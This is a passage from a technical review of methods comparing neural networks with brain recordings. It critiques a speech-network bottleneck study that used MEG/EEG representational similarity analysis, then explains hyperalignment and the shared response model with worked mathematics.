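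The network was trained to identify speech sounds, not place or manner. Each consonant has one place and one manner, so the training carried some of this information indirectly, but it did not require "b", "p" and "m" to lie near one another because the lips make all three. Some of that grouping may come from the sound itself, since nasals sound alike, and testing an untrained network would have shown how much. The improvement over the layers suggests that training sharpened the grouping. However, a narrow layer can also lower the index by dropping variation unrelated to the labels, such as differences in loudness, because this tightens every cluster.

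The index cannot show whether one unit detects nasals and another detects lip sounds because, like an RDM of Euclidean distances, it stays the same when the 26-dimensional space is rotated. Wingfield and colleagues also note that the features describe how the sounds are arranged in the layer as a whole, and that the clusters do not imply units that track single features.

### Matching the layers to cortex over time

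Sixteen native speakers of British English heard the 400 words, all spoken by one woman, while Wingfield and colleagues recorded MEG from 306 channels and EEG from 70 electrodes. They combined the recordings with each person's MRI scan to estimate activity on the cortical surface. The analysis covered the superior temporal cortex, along the upper side of the temporal lobe, and Heschl's gyrus, the fold that contains primary auditory cortex. Together these regions contained 661 points in the left hemisphere and 613 in the right.

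Because speech unfolds over time, the researchers built a series of RDMs for each layer. For every 10 ms step through the words, they computed a 400 × 400 RDM from the layer's activity, using correlation distance. The shortest word lasted 285 ms, which allowed 27 RDMs per layer. For the brain, they moved a searchlight with a radius of 20 mm over the cortex and built an RDM from each 25 ms window of activity.

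Sound also takes time to reach the cortex and for the cortex to process it. The network's response to a moment of speech should therefore resemble the brain's response somewhat later. To find the delay, Wingfield and colleagues shifted the two series of RDMs against each other. For a latency of $k$ milliseconds, the score at one cortical point in one listener is

$$\bar\rho(k)=\frac{1}{27}\sum_{t}\rho\big(\mathrm{RDM}_{\text{layer}}(t),\ \mathrm{RDM}_{\text{brain}}(t+k)\big),$$

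where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. They computed the score for every latency from 0 to 250 ms in steps of 10 ms. A $t$-test across the 16 listeners then showed where and at what delay the scores were reliably above zero, with a correction for the number of points and latencies.

In the left hemisphere, the input layer matched the back of the superior temporal cortex at 0 to 70 ms, then Heschl's gyrus and a region further forward at 140 to 210 ms. The region of significant match grew from the input to layer 3, shrank at layer 4 and disappeared at layer 5. It reappeared in the front of the superior temporal cortex at layer 6 and the bottleneck. The output layer showed no significant match. For all the hidden layers that matched, including the bottleneck, the region was largest at about 170 ms.

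Wingfield and colleagues conclude that the auditory cortex has a "quasi-hierarchical" organisation that resembles the order of the network's layers. The timing only partly supports this. The input layer has an early match with cortex that the deeper layers lack, but the matches for layers 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 all peak at about the same time, so the peaks do not get steadily later from one learned layer to the next.

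The match with cortex was also already strong at layer 6, the 1,000-unit layer before the bottleneck, so the bottleneck alone does not explain its return. The bottleneck did preserve the match, which is still informative because compressing 1,000 units into 26 could have destroyed it.

### How far the cluster sizes can be trusted

The rise and fall across layers is in cluster extent, the number of cortical points that pass a significance threshold. Cluster extent does not measure how closely a layer's geometry resembles the brain's. A layer that resembles the brain weakly over a wide area can have a larger cluster than one that resembles it strongly in one spot.

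The statistical method favours wide areas further. Before testing, Wingfield and colleagues replaced the $t$-value at each point with an enhanced score,

$$\int_0^{t} h^2\,e(h)\,dh,$$

where $e(h)$ is the size of the connected group of points whose values exceed $h$. If the group has the same size $e$ at every height, the score is $et^3/3$. A weak match with $t=2$ across 100 points then scores 267, while a strong match with $t=4$ across 10 points scores 213. The method is a reasonable way to detect faint, spread-out signals, but its results say little about strength. The searchlight widens the clusters as well, because neighbouring patches with a radius of 20 mm contain mostly the same data.

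Wingfield and colleagues tested each layer's correlation against zero but never tested the layers against one another. Layer 5 may have fallen just short of the threshold in the left hemisphere, and it did have a very small significant cluster in the right. Showing that layer 5 resembles cortex less than the bottleneck would require a direct comparison, such as subtracting one layer's correlation from the other's in each of the 16 listeners and testing the differences.

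Cluster size also depends partly on how consistently a layer's best match is located across listeners. RSA allows for individual differences in fine patterns, because each listener's RDM is computed from that listener's own cortex. But the group test compares listeners at the same anatomical position, so if the best match lies in slightly different places in different people, the group cluster shrinks even when every individual match is strong.

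The input layer's RDMs came from only the central 25 ms frame, but the hidden layers draw on the full 125 ms. Layers 2 and 3 may therefore fit better than the input partly because they use more of the sound, and not only because of what the network learned. The latencies are also approximate. The input layer and layers 2 and 4 matched significantly at a latency of 0 ms, too early for cortex to have responded, and Wingfield and colleagues attribute this to the width of the time windows.

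The input layer's late match also looks like a weaker version of the hidden layers' match. Wingfield and colleagues acknowledge that acoustic and phonetic information are correlated, but they did not remove the acoustic part before testing the deeper layers. They also did not compare the bottleneck with a simple RDM built by hand from place and manner features. The study therefore shows that the 26-unit geometry is related to the geometry of auditory cortex, but it does not show that the layer captures anything about cortex beyond standard phonetic features.

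### Moving the bottleneck

Wingfield and colleagues found no sign of layer 5's representation in the brain, and reasoned that its computations may matter less for recognising speech. They therefore trained new networks with the 26-unit layer in position 4, 5 or 6, each with about as many weights as the original, and one network of the same size with no bottleneck. Their main test used 5.5 hours of broadcasts by 285 speakers, and a smaller one used the 400 words from the brain experiment.

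| Position of the 26-unit layer | Held-out frames labelled correctly | Word errors, broadcasts | Word errors, 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 41.1% | 33.5% | 7.3% |
| Layer 5 | 42.3% | 32.3% | 5.8% |
| Layer 6 | 42.3% | 32.4% | 6.3% |
| Layer 7 (original) | 41.5% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| No bottleneck | 42.3% | 32.3% | 5.8% |

Moving the bottleneck to layer 5 cut the word error rate on the broadcasts by one percentage point, a relative improvement of about 3%. That is a worthwhile gain for a change that adds no weights. On the 400 words, the difference between 6.5% and 5.8% is only about three words.

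The last row weakens the claim that the brain data led to the improvement. The network without a bottleneck matched the best network on all three measures at the reported precision. Wingfield and colleagues place it marginally behind and call the difference insignificant. If removing the bottleneck works as well as moving it to the layer suggested by the brain data, the original position was probably the problem.

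The network's architecture is a plausible explanation for this, without any appeal to the brain. In the original network the bottleneck feeds the outputs directly, so the summed inputs to the 6,027 output units can vary in only 26 independent directions. The same limit on linear readouts applies when a 26-unit layer predicts voxels. Removing the bottleneck or putting wider layers between it and the outputs lifts the limit. Placing the bottleneck at position 4 also lifts it, but leaves only two layers to process the sound beforehand, which may be why that position did worst.

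The redesign changed the widths of the layers as well as the position of the bottleneck, so the table does not show how much each change contributed. Each network has only about five million weights in total, fewer than a direct connection from 1,000 units to the outputs would need. A wide final layer must therefore have fewer than about 830 units.

How closely a layer matched cortex also did not predict how well a bottleneck would work there. Layer 6 matched cortex strongly, so by the original reasoning it should have been a poor place to narrow the network, yet a bottleneck there gave 32.4%. Layer 4 matched cortex less strongly than layer 3, but a bottleneck there gave the most errors.

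Wingfield and colleagues had hoped that the redesigned networks would learn representations closer to those of human cortex, but they tested this indirectly. Davies–Bouldin clustering improved in the networks with the bottleneck at layers 5 and 6, but the researchers did not compare those networks with the brain recordings, so we don't know whether the more accurate network was also more brain-like. The redesign does show that a network can pass speech through 26 units halfway along and lose no accuracy compared with a network of equal size without this restriction.

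### What later speech models add

Later studies have mostly used larger networks and recordings from inside the skull. Several use self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled sound by filling in or identifying missing stretches. Others use recurrent models, which carry information forward from earlier sound. These studies test several of the ideas behind the bottleneck study under better conditions, though all the layers they compare have more than 26 units.

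Scalp recordings had already shown a match between recurrent networks and the brain. In *Human EEG and Recurrent Neural Networks Exhibit Common Temporal Dynamics*, Hashemnia, Grasse and colleagues (2021) played 25 spoken passages to 15 people and to Deep Speech, a recogniser with one recurrent layer. The similarity between the network's RDMs and the EEG RDM rose with depth and peaked at the recurrent layer. They also ran 100 untrained copies of the network, a control that Wingfield and colleagues did not have, because a network with random weights still passes on some of the rhythm of speech.

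Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, used linear prediction to test how well five speech networks matched electrode recordings from nine people. They compared each layer with a strong baseline of hand-built acoustic and phonetic features. In the superior temporal gyrus, the ridge along the outer side of the temporal lobe, the best layer of the self-supervised model HuBERT was the tenth of its 12 main layers, which explained 23% more variance than the baseline. In Heschl's gyrus the best layer explained only 3.4% more, which could easily be chance. Because plain acoustic features do about as well there, the claim that early network layers work like primary auditory cortex needs care.

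The clearest evidence for an ordering of layers along the cortex comes from Keshishian, Mischler and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel hierarchical encoding of linguistic representations in the human auditory cortex*. They recorded from electrodes in 15 epilepsy patients listening to 30 minutes of stories and found 291 sites that responded to speech. For each site, they identified the layer of a recurrent recogniser that best predicted its activity. Sites further from primary auditory cortex tended to have deeper best layers, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Layer depth correlated more weakly with the site's response delay, at 0.37. Because the network processes sound strictly in order, it cannot use speech the listener has not yet heard.

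They also found that sites matching the deeper layers lay mostly in the left hemisphere, while the network has no hemispheres. The senior researcher, Nima Mesgarani, told Fadelli (2026) in *Human brain and AI speech recognition decode speech in similar step-by-step stages* that this difference still needs explaining.

Training affects what such a network represents. Keshishian and colleagues tried to decode English linguistic features from three networks, one trained on English, one trained on French and one untrained. The French network represented pitch as well as the English one did and kept fairly strong information about phonemes, but it represented higher-level features weakly. The untrained network represented nearly everything weakly. They did not compare these three networks with the brain, so the result does not show that training on English produced the match with cortex.

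The bottleneck study left open what the matches consist of. Shimizu and colleagues examined this question in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (2025). They used Whisper and two self-supervised models, HuBERT and WavLM, to predict recordings from 1,268 electrodes in nine patients listening to a podcast. They then measured how much of each model's success could also be explained by six sets of named features, ranging from the frequency content of the sound to phonemes, grammar and word meaning. These features accounted for more than 95% of the variance that the earliest layers captured and more than 75% of what the latest layers captured.

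The list is not entirely simple, because Shimizu and colleagues obtained the meaning features by asking GPT-4, a large language model, 56 yes-or-no questions about each word. The networks also explained a part that the features did not. This part grew with depth and model size, and it was largest in the superior temporal gyrus and in a frontal area involved in language. Still, if named features explain most of what networks with hundreds of millions of weights share with cortex, the same may well be true of a 26-unit layer that sorts sounds by place and manner.

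*A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space* (2025) linked Whisper's internal representations to 100 hours of recordings made while people held everyday conversations, whereas the earlier bottleneck study used 400 isolated words in a single voice.

It is still unclear whether a better recogniser is also a better model of the brain. Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2025), in *Better audio representations are more brain-like*, compared 36 audio models with fMRI responses to 165 everyday sounds. The correlation between a model's overall score on six listening tasks and its fit to auditory cortex was above 0.8. Models trained on varied audio did best, and a version trained only on speech did considerably worse than versions trained on music or mixed sounds. But the test sounds were also varied, which puts a speech-only network at a disadvantage it might not have with spoken words.

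Brodbeck, Hannagan and Magnuson (2025), in *Recurrent neural networks as neuro-computational models of human speech recognition*, compared variants of one kind of small recurrent network. The networks' activity predicted MEG responses to spoken words better than acoustic features alone, but the fit did not closely follow recognition accuracy. It depended more on the format of the training target. Networks with a separate output for each word fitted better than networks trained to produce a vector describing the word's meaning. The study compared only two summary signals from each network with the brain responses, total activity and increases in that activity, so its result concerns timing and not representational geometry.

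These findings may be compatible. Large differences in training data and quality could affect the fit to the brain across dozens of models, while the training target matters more among small networks that all learn the same task. The choice of comparison also matters. In the simulated fMRI experiments in *Signatures of the Auditory Cortex Reveal Discrepancies Across Speech Recognition Models*, models trained on units smaller than words, such as phonemes, did better than self-supervised and word-level models. Those experiments tested whether a model reproduces known response patterns of auditory cortex, not whether it predicts responses to individual sounds. On that test, the bottleneck network's targets, which were parts of speech sounds, look like a good choice.

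A ranking of layers or models from a single measure, such as cluster extent, can change with the choice of measure, even when the recordings and models stay the same. *Do Models Hear Like Us?* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 audio language models, which combine speech input with a large language model, with EEG from people listening to a chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GLM-4-Voice ranked first on Spearman RSA (0.20) but ninth on linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure based on shared variation. The larger version of Ultravox ranked last on Spearman RSA (0.14) but first on linear CKA. The RDMs in this study compared moments within a sentence, not different stimuli, so the scores are not directly comparable with those of the bottleneck study.

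Wingfield and colleagues changed the layout of their network after inspecting a map, but did not train it on the brain recordings. More recent work trains networks directly on brain responses. *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data* (2025) is one such study and, according to its title, found improvements both in predicting brain activity and in other listening tasks. This kind of training tests whether brain data can improve a network more directly than moving a layer does, because the data can change every weight. It still needs a comparison with a network that received the same amount of extra training on something else.

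All of these comparisons depend on what the recordings can detect. *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* (2026) reports recordings from 624 single neurons in the front part of the superior temporal gyrus of three people, close to where the bottleneck layer had matched the MEG and EEG data. Phonetic information and word meaning occupied separate sets of directions in the neurons' joint activity. The phonetic activity was also tied in time to the meaning of the whole word, which the researchers interpret as a sign of prediction from higher levels. Nearby electrodes on the surface of the cortex did not detect the effect. In the network with the 26-unit layer, later layers cannot influence earlier ones, so the network could not reproduce such an effect, and a comparison based on MEG and EEG would probably miss the difference.

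## Hyperalignment: rotating different brains into one space

When researchers average brain data across people, or test a group result at one spot on the cortex, they assume that the spot has the same function in everyone. Anatomical alignment does not ensure this for fine-grained patterns.

Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby (2018), in *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome*, measured how loosely different people's brains match. From scans of 11 people watching the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, they computed a connectivity profile for each voxel, which lists the correlations between its activity over time and that of every other voxel. They calculated the intersubject correlation, which is the correlation between one person's values and the average of everyone else's.

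Anatomical alignment is too coarse to match fine patterns across people. With it, a voxel's profile correlated with other people's profiles at the same position only 0.005 more than with their profiles one voxel (3 mm) away, and 0.05 more than with those 12 mm away. After hyperalignment, the drop over 3 mm was 0.21. Neighbouring voxels therefore differ a good deal, in ways that people share.

Anatomical warping can shift and stretch the cortical sheet, but it keeps neighbouring points next to each other. People may carry the same information in different mixtures of voxels. Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues (2018) argue in *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* that matching brains by their anatomy cannot, even in principle, line up fine patterns across people. Hyperalignment instead allows every voxel in a region to contribute to every dimension of a common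 space.

### Finding the best rotation

Let $B$ hold one person's responses to $n$ stimuli in $p$ voxels, with one row per stimulus, and let $M$ be a template of the same size that stands for the group. Hyperalignment looks for the matrix $R$ that brings $BR$ as close as possible to $M$:

$$\min_R\ \lVert BR-M\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad RR^{T}=I.$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The condition makes $R$ orthogonal, so it can only rotate and reflect. The rotation happens in a space with one axis per voxel, not in the physical space of the scanner. Each column of $R$ contains weights for the person's voxels, so each dimension of the common space is a mixture of voxels, and the mixture differs from person to person.

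Schönemann solved this problem, known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, in 1966. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert BR-M\rVert^2=\lVert B\rVert^2+\lVert M\rVert^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^{T}B^{T}M),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on $R$, so the best $R$ is the one that makes it largest. The singular value decomposition splits $B^{T}M$ into $U\Sigma V^{T}$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\sigma_k$ that are never negative. Writing $Z=V^{T}R^{T}U$, the term to maximise becomes

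$$\mathrm{tr}(Z\Sigma)=\sum_k z_{kk}\,\sigma_k.$$

Since $Z$ is also orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity matrix. This gives $R=UV^{T}$.

### Two people, two voxels, three stimuli

Suppose that two people see the same three stimuli and that we record two voxels in each. Person A serves as the template.

| Stimulus | Person A | Person B | Person B after rotation |
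|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Before the rotation, the first voxel's responses correlate at 0.5 between the two people and the second voxel's at −0.5. Swapping person B's voxels would not be enough. B's second voxel responds exactly as A's first does, but B's first voxel falls whenever A's second rises. The calculation gives

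$$B^{T}M=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying the two outer matrices gives

$$R=UV^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a quarter turn that maps B's patterns exactly onto A's, raising both voxel correlations to 1. The distances between stimuli are $\sqrt2$, 1 and 1 in both people, before and after the rotation. Real data never match this well, because of noise and because people's brains also differ in what they encode.

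### Building the template

Aligning more than two people requires choosing a template. In the original method, the analyst picks one person arbitrarily as the reference, aligns a second person to the first, averages the two, aligns a third person to that average, and so on. Guntupalli and colleagues weight each new person and the running average equally, so the last person added accounts for half of the provisional template.

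Two more passes correct this imbalance. In the second pass, the analyst aligns each person's original data to the unweighted average of everyone else's, which keeps that person's own noise out of the target. The average of these aligned data becomes the final template, and the third pass uses it to compute each person's final $R$.

This procedure alternates between finding the rotations for a given template and finding the template for given rotations, each of which is easy to solve. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), which applies a similar procedure to neural networks, notes that it converges to a local minimum. A different starting reference could therefore lead to a somewhat different common space.

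The axes of the common space also have no special meaning. Rotating the template and everyone's data together doesn't change how well they match, so the analyst can choose axes that suit the question. According to *Hyperalignment*, a direction chosen to separate faces from objects accounted for 7% of the variance in one region's responses to a film, while the direction with the most variance accounted for 22%.

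The transpose $R^{T}$ maps data from the common space back into one person's cortex. Researchers have used it to predict where a person's face-selective areas lie from other people's responses to faces alone. In several visual areas, the predicted map correlated at over 0.80 with the map measured in that person. The rotations therefore recover real features of individual brains rather than only making the data look alike.

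### Why the method needs films

Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues introduced hyperalignment in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space* (2011), using data from 21 people who watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner. They studied the ventral temporal cortex, the part of the brain's underside that contains the fusiform face area, and used 500 voxels from each hemisphere. They derived the rotations from responses to one half of the film and tested them on responses to the other.

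In the test, a program took one person's responses to an 18-second segment and looked for the best match among other people's average responses to more than 1,000 segments. Two further tests used rotations derived from the film to identify which category of still picture a person was viewing.

| Test | Anatomical alignment | Hyperalignment | Classifier trained on the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
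| Film segments (chance under 1%) | 32.0% | 70.6% | Not possible |
| Seven kinds of face and object (chance 14.3%) | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Six animal species (chance 16.7%) | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

After hyperalignment, a classifier trained on other people's brain data did as well as one trained on the person's own. The comparison slightly favors hyperalignment, because the classifier for faces and objects had 441 training patterns when it used other people's data but only 49 when it used one person's. However, anatomical alignment had the same advantage in training data and did much worse.

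Haxby and colleagues then derived the rotations from the still pictures instead of the film. These rotations worked well for the pictures, and for the animals they were more accurate than the film's rotations (76.2% against 68.0%). They worked poorly for the film. Among the ten people who had seen the faces and objects, accuracy on film segments was 17.6% with rotations from the pictures and 65.8% with rotations from the film. Among the 11 who had seen the animals, it was 28.3% and 74.9%.

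A rotation of $p$ voxels has $p(p-1)/2$ free parameters, or 124,750 for 500 voxels, but the matrix $B^{T}M$ cannot have more independent directions than there are stimuli. In every direction that the stimuli do not reach, $\sigma_k$ is zero, so any rotation within those directions fits equally well and the software in effect picks one at random. Responses to later stimuli that drive those directions will be misaligned.

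A film evokes brain responses in many more directions than a few kinds of picture do. Accuracy kept rising as Haxby and colleagues used more of the film, up to about 85 minutes. The benefit did not depend on the film showing the same things as the test pictures. When they deleted every scene with a monkey, dog, insect or bird, along with the 30 seconds after each, accuracy in classifying animal pictures barely changed (67.1% against 67.6%).

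*Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* offers another remedy. It adds a prior that specifies which rotations are plausible before seeing the data. The prior can favour rotations that combine nearby voxels. It settles the undetermined directions, so there is a single best rotation, which depends partly on how the researcher sets the prior.

This matters for comparisons with networks, because the images chosen for RSA are often too few to align people well. The 872 shared photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset would leave more than 4,000 directions undetermined in a region of 5,000 voxels. A separate film scan avoids the problem and lets researchers fit the rotations and test the network on different data.

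### A fixed region keeps its geometry

In the two-person example, the rotation changed the voxel correlations but not the distances. The earlier proof about RSA shows that no rotation changes the distances. Hyperaligning a fixed region therefore leaves each person's Euclidean RDM unchanged, and so their RSA score against any network layer is unchanged too. A researcher who computes one RDM per person in a fixed region and then averages the scores gains nothing from hyperalignment.

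The result changes if the researcher averages people's patterns before computing the RDM. Without rotation, the average patterns of persons A and B are (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and every distance is shorter by a factor of $\sqrt2$. If the two people's codes had differed by a half turn, their patterns would have averaged to zero. Shorter distances are harder to detect in noisy data, so the network would probably score worse against the unaligned average than against the aligned one.

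Other steps in the analysis can also change the geometry. Reducing the number of dimensions in the common space distorts distances. So does standardising each voxel's responses, because it stretches some axes more than others. Van Uden and colleagues do this before and after every rotation. *Through their eyes* describes a version that adds a single scale factor for each person, which is harmless for RSA.

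### Aligning the whole cortex

A single rotation of the whole cortex could mix a voxel at the back of the brain with one at the front. Guntupalli, Haxby and others prevented this in 2016 by combining many small rotations, and the 2018 study used the same procedure. For each of 20,484 points on the cortical surface, the 2018 study took a searchlight with a radius of 20 mm, containing 235 selected voxels on average, and found each person's best rotation within it. It then added each person's rotations into one large matrix, using zero for voxel pairs outside a given searchlight. More than 98% of the entries in this matrix are zero, and it can move information by up to about 4 cm.

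The sum of several rotations is usually not a rotation. Suppose two overlapping searchlights both contain voxels 1 and 2, and one leaves both unchanged while the other flips the sign of voxel 2. Adding the two matrices doubles voxel 1 and erases voxel 2. The summed matrix therefore strengthens whatever the overlapping searchlights transform in the same way and weakens the rest.

The searchlight version can also change a small patch's RDM, because it moves information across the patch's borders. Suppose a strip of four voxels is divided into two patches, with voxels 1 and 2 in the first and voxels 3 and 4 in the second. Only voxel 2 distinguishes faces from houses in person A, and only voxel 3 does in person B. The distance between a face and a house in the first patch is then 1 for A and 0 for B. Aligning B to A over the whole strip swaps B's voxels 2 and 3, so the distance in the first patch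 becomes 1 in both people. The distance across the whole strip is 1 in both people before and after alignment.

### How large the gains are

The rise from 1.0% to 13.7% in identifying film segments, mentioned earlier, comes from the 2018 study of 11 film viewers. Guntupalli and colleagues used 15-second segments, tested the alignment in spheres of about 100 voxels and averaged the results over 24 regions with visual, auditory, cognitive and social functions. Both rates are much lower than those in the 2011 experiment, probably because the spheres held a tenth as many voxels and many of the regions lay outside visual cortex.

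The second measure was the intersubject correlation of geometry. For each sphere, Guntupalli and colleagues computed the similarity between the responses at every pair of moments in half the film, more than 800,000 pairs, and correlated each person's similarities with the average of everyone else's. This correlation rose from 0.210 to 0.322.

A rotation within a fixed region could not have produced this rise, so *Hyperalignment* attributes it to information moving into and out of each sphere. It concludes that RSA on anatomically aligned data misses most of the fine detail that people's local geometries share.

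That explanation is probably partly right, but two other effects could contribute. Guntupalli and colleagues measured similarity with Pearson correlations across voxels, which a rotation can change even in a fixed region. The summed matrices also give noisy voxels less weight, so people's RDMs may agree better because they contain less noise.

A control for connectivity profiles gives some idea of how much the filtering matters. Guntupalli and colleagues transformed each person's data with a different reference brain, which filtered the data but left them matched only by anatomy. The intersubject correlation of the profiles was 0.15 after anatomical alignment, 0.22 after filtering alone and 0.67 after full hyperalignment, so filtering accounted for about an eighth of the gain. The same control for geometry would show how much of the rise from 0.210 to 0.322 comes from moving information between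 patches.

### What this means for comparisons with a network

After searchlight hyperalignment, the RDM at each map location describes a weighted mixture of voxels, some of which may be centimetres away, rather than the tissue at that location in each person. Map locations are positions in the reference brain, so in the four-voxel strip, a layer that separates faces from houses matches the first patch if A is the reference and the second patch if B is. A map of where a network's geometry appears in the cortex therefore has a coarser resolution than the searchlight size implies.

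This matters most when the alignment uses larger patches than the comparison. *Attention Selectively Reshapes the Geometry of Distributed Semantic Representation* aligned people in searchlights of 200 voxels, using their responses to a nature documentary, and then computed RDMs in searchlights of 100 voxels. Larger alignment patches can correct larger differences between people but reduce spatial precision. According to *Hyperalignment*, nobody had systematically examined which size is best. Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion (2026), in *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding*, still describe the balance between matching function and preserving anatomy as the core issue. Their method builds the shape of the cortex into the alignment.

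Hyperalignment can also raise a network's score without making the comparison more informative about the network. If the filtering removes noise from the brain's RDM, most layers that resemble that RDM at all will score higher. The ranking of layers is more reliable, because the rotations come from the brain data alone and do not favour any particular layer. The safest course is to report scores with and without hyperalignment, along with a filtering control. If only the aligned data match the network, the shared information probably lies in different places in different people.

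Han, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision*, give a recent example of combining hyperalignment with representational similarity analysis. They scanned 23 people watching 90 short clips of everyday actions and, in a separate session, the second half of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. They derived the alignment from responses to the film, applied it to responses to the clips, and then computed RDMs to compare with nine models. One person's RDM correlated with the average of the others at up to 0.75, which is high enough to distinguish good models from bad ones.

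### Aligning by connections

Hyperalignment as described so far needs everyone to see the same stimuli at the same times, so that the rows of their tables correspond. Connectivity hyperalignment removes this requirement by making each row stand for a target elsewhere in the cortex. Each entry is the correlation between a voxel's activity and the target's activity over time. The procedure for finding the rotations stays the same.

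Guntupalli and colleagues used 3,852 targets, three for each of 1,284 small patches spread over the cortex. They could use the film data to compare this version directly with the response-based one.

| Measure | Anatomical alignment | Aligned by responses | Aligned by connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments identified | 1.04% | 13.65% | 10.37% |
| Intersubject correlation of geometry | 0.210 | 0.322 | 0.308 |
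| Intersubject correlation of connectivity profiles | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Each version works best on the kind of data it was built from, but also achieves most of the gain on the other kind. Patterns of connection and patterns of response therefore seem to share much of their fine structure.

Connectivity hyperalignment also works on scans of people at rest. Guntupalli and colleagues applied it to about 15 minutes of resting scans from each of 20 people in the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. In a second session, the intersubject correlation of connectivity profiles was 0.66, compared with 0.35 after the project's own alignment, which uses functional as well as anatomical features. Profiles from two sessions of the same person correlated at 0.64, so other people's data predicted a person's connections about as well as that person's own earlier scan did.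 But averaging over 19 other people removes noise that remains in a single scan.

The rotations from resting scans also raised the average correlation between people's responses to simple tasks from 0.58 to 0.65. *Hyperalignment* cautions that nobody had yet shown that such rotations work for a wide variety of stimuli.

Researchers can also align brains region by region. *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies* divided the cortex into 360 regions, described each cortical point by its correlations with the average activity of all 360, and computed a separate rotation for each region. Because each rotation stays within its region, it preserves the region's Euclidean geometry.

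For network comparisons, the main advantage is that people do not need to have seen the same images. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, where most photographs were shown to only one person, researchers could derive the rotations from each person's full set of scans instead of the 872 shared photographs.

### The same rotation between networks

Two networks with the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting weights, usually perform the same task with different units. In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked whether the two codes differ only by a rotation. They proved that two sets of activity patterns have the same similarity matrix if and only if each is an orthogonal transformation of one shared set. For a fixed region or layer, a perfect RSA match is therefore equivalent to a perfect match after rotation,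 provided that both use suitable measures. Hyperalignment also provides the rotation, which can map new data from one system to the other.

Lu and colleagues then trained 40 networks to classify small photographs, ten copies for each combination of two designs and two data sets. They aligned the copies with the shared response model, a relative of hyperalignment, and tested the fit on new images. For the simpler design, a shared code explained 91% of the variance in the last hidden layer on one data set and 89% on the other. It explained less in the earlier layers of that design and in the deeper design, ResNet18.

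They suggest that the last layers agree because the output layer can read any rotated version of a code equally well. But an output layer could undo any invertible mixing of the units, including mixing that stretches some directions and squashes others, so this doesn't explain why the networks differ by little more than a rotation. Training must also push the networks towards similar distances, possibly because they all start from small random weights and learn from the same images.

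Networks of different designs have layers of different widths, but a rotation needs tables with the same number of columns. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* fills the narrower tables with columns of zeros. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) first reduces every network to the same number of dimensions, then alternately updates the rotations and the template until the fit stops improving. Either method would also let a researcher rotate a 26-unit bottleneck layer towards a patch of 235 voxels. But a rotation cannot add dimensions, so the layer's patterns would still fill at most 26 of the 235, and any variation in the patch outside those dimensions would count as mismatch.

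A rotation also cannot correct differences in how strongly features are emphasized. Rotation alone may not be enough even between networks, and *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) adds a step after the rotation to correct the remaining differences in direction.

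## Other shared-space models and what they assume

Hyperalignment gives the common space as many dimensions as there are voxels and maps each person's data into it using only rotations. Other methods use fewer dimensions, allow stretching as well, or don't require shared stimuli. Each method relies on assumptions about how people's brains correspond, and any comparison between a network layer and the common space relies on them too.

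### The shared response model

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, describe a group's brain activity with a small number of time courses that everyone shares. They lay out person $i$'s data as a matrix $X_i$ with one row for each of $v$ voxels and one column for each moment of a film or story. The model is

$$X_i \approx W_iS,\qquad W_i^{T}W_i=I.$$

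$S$ holds $k$ time courses that everyone shares. Each of the $k$ columns of $W_i$ shows how strongly each of person $i$'s voxels follows one time course. The columns are orthonormal, meaning they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The researcher chooses $k$, which is usually far smaller than the number of voxels.

Fitting alternates between two steps, as in hyperalignment. With the maps fixed, the best $S$ is the average of $W_i^{T}X_i$ across people. With $S$ fixed, the best $W_i$ is $UV^{T}$ from the singular value decomposition of $X_iS^{T}$. To add a new person, the researcher keeps $S$ and computes only that person's $W$.

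If $k$ equals the number of voxels, the model reduces to hyperalignment. If $k$ is smaller, it matters where the researcher measures the error. Because the columns of $W_i$ are orthonormal,

$$\lVert X_i-W_iS\rVert^2=\big(\lVert X_i\rVert^2-\lVert W_i^{T}X_i\rVert^2\big)+\lVert W_i^{T}X_i-S\rVert^2.$$

The bracket is the activity that the $k$ dimensions leave out, and the last term is the disagreement between people within those dimensions. Minimising only the last term favours directions in which everyone's cortex is almost inactive.

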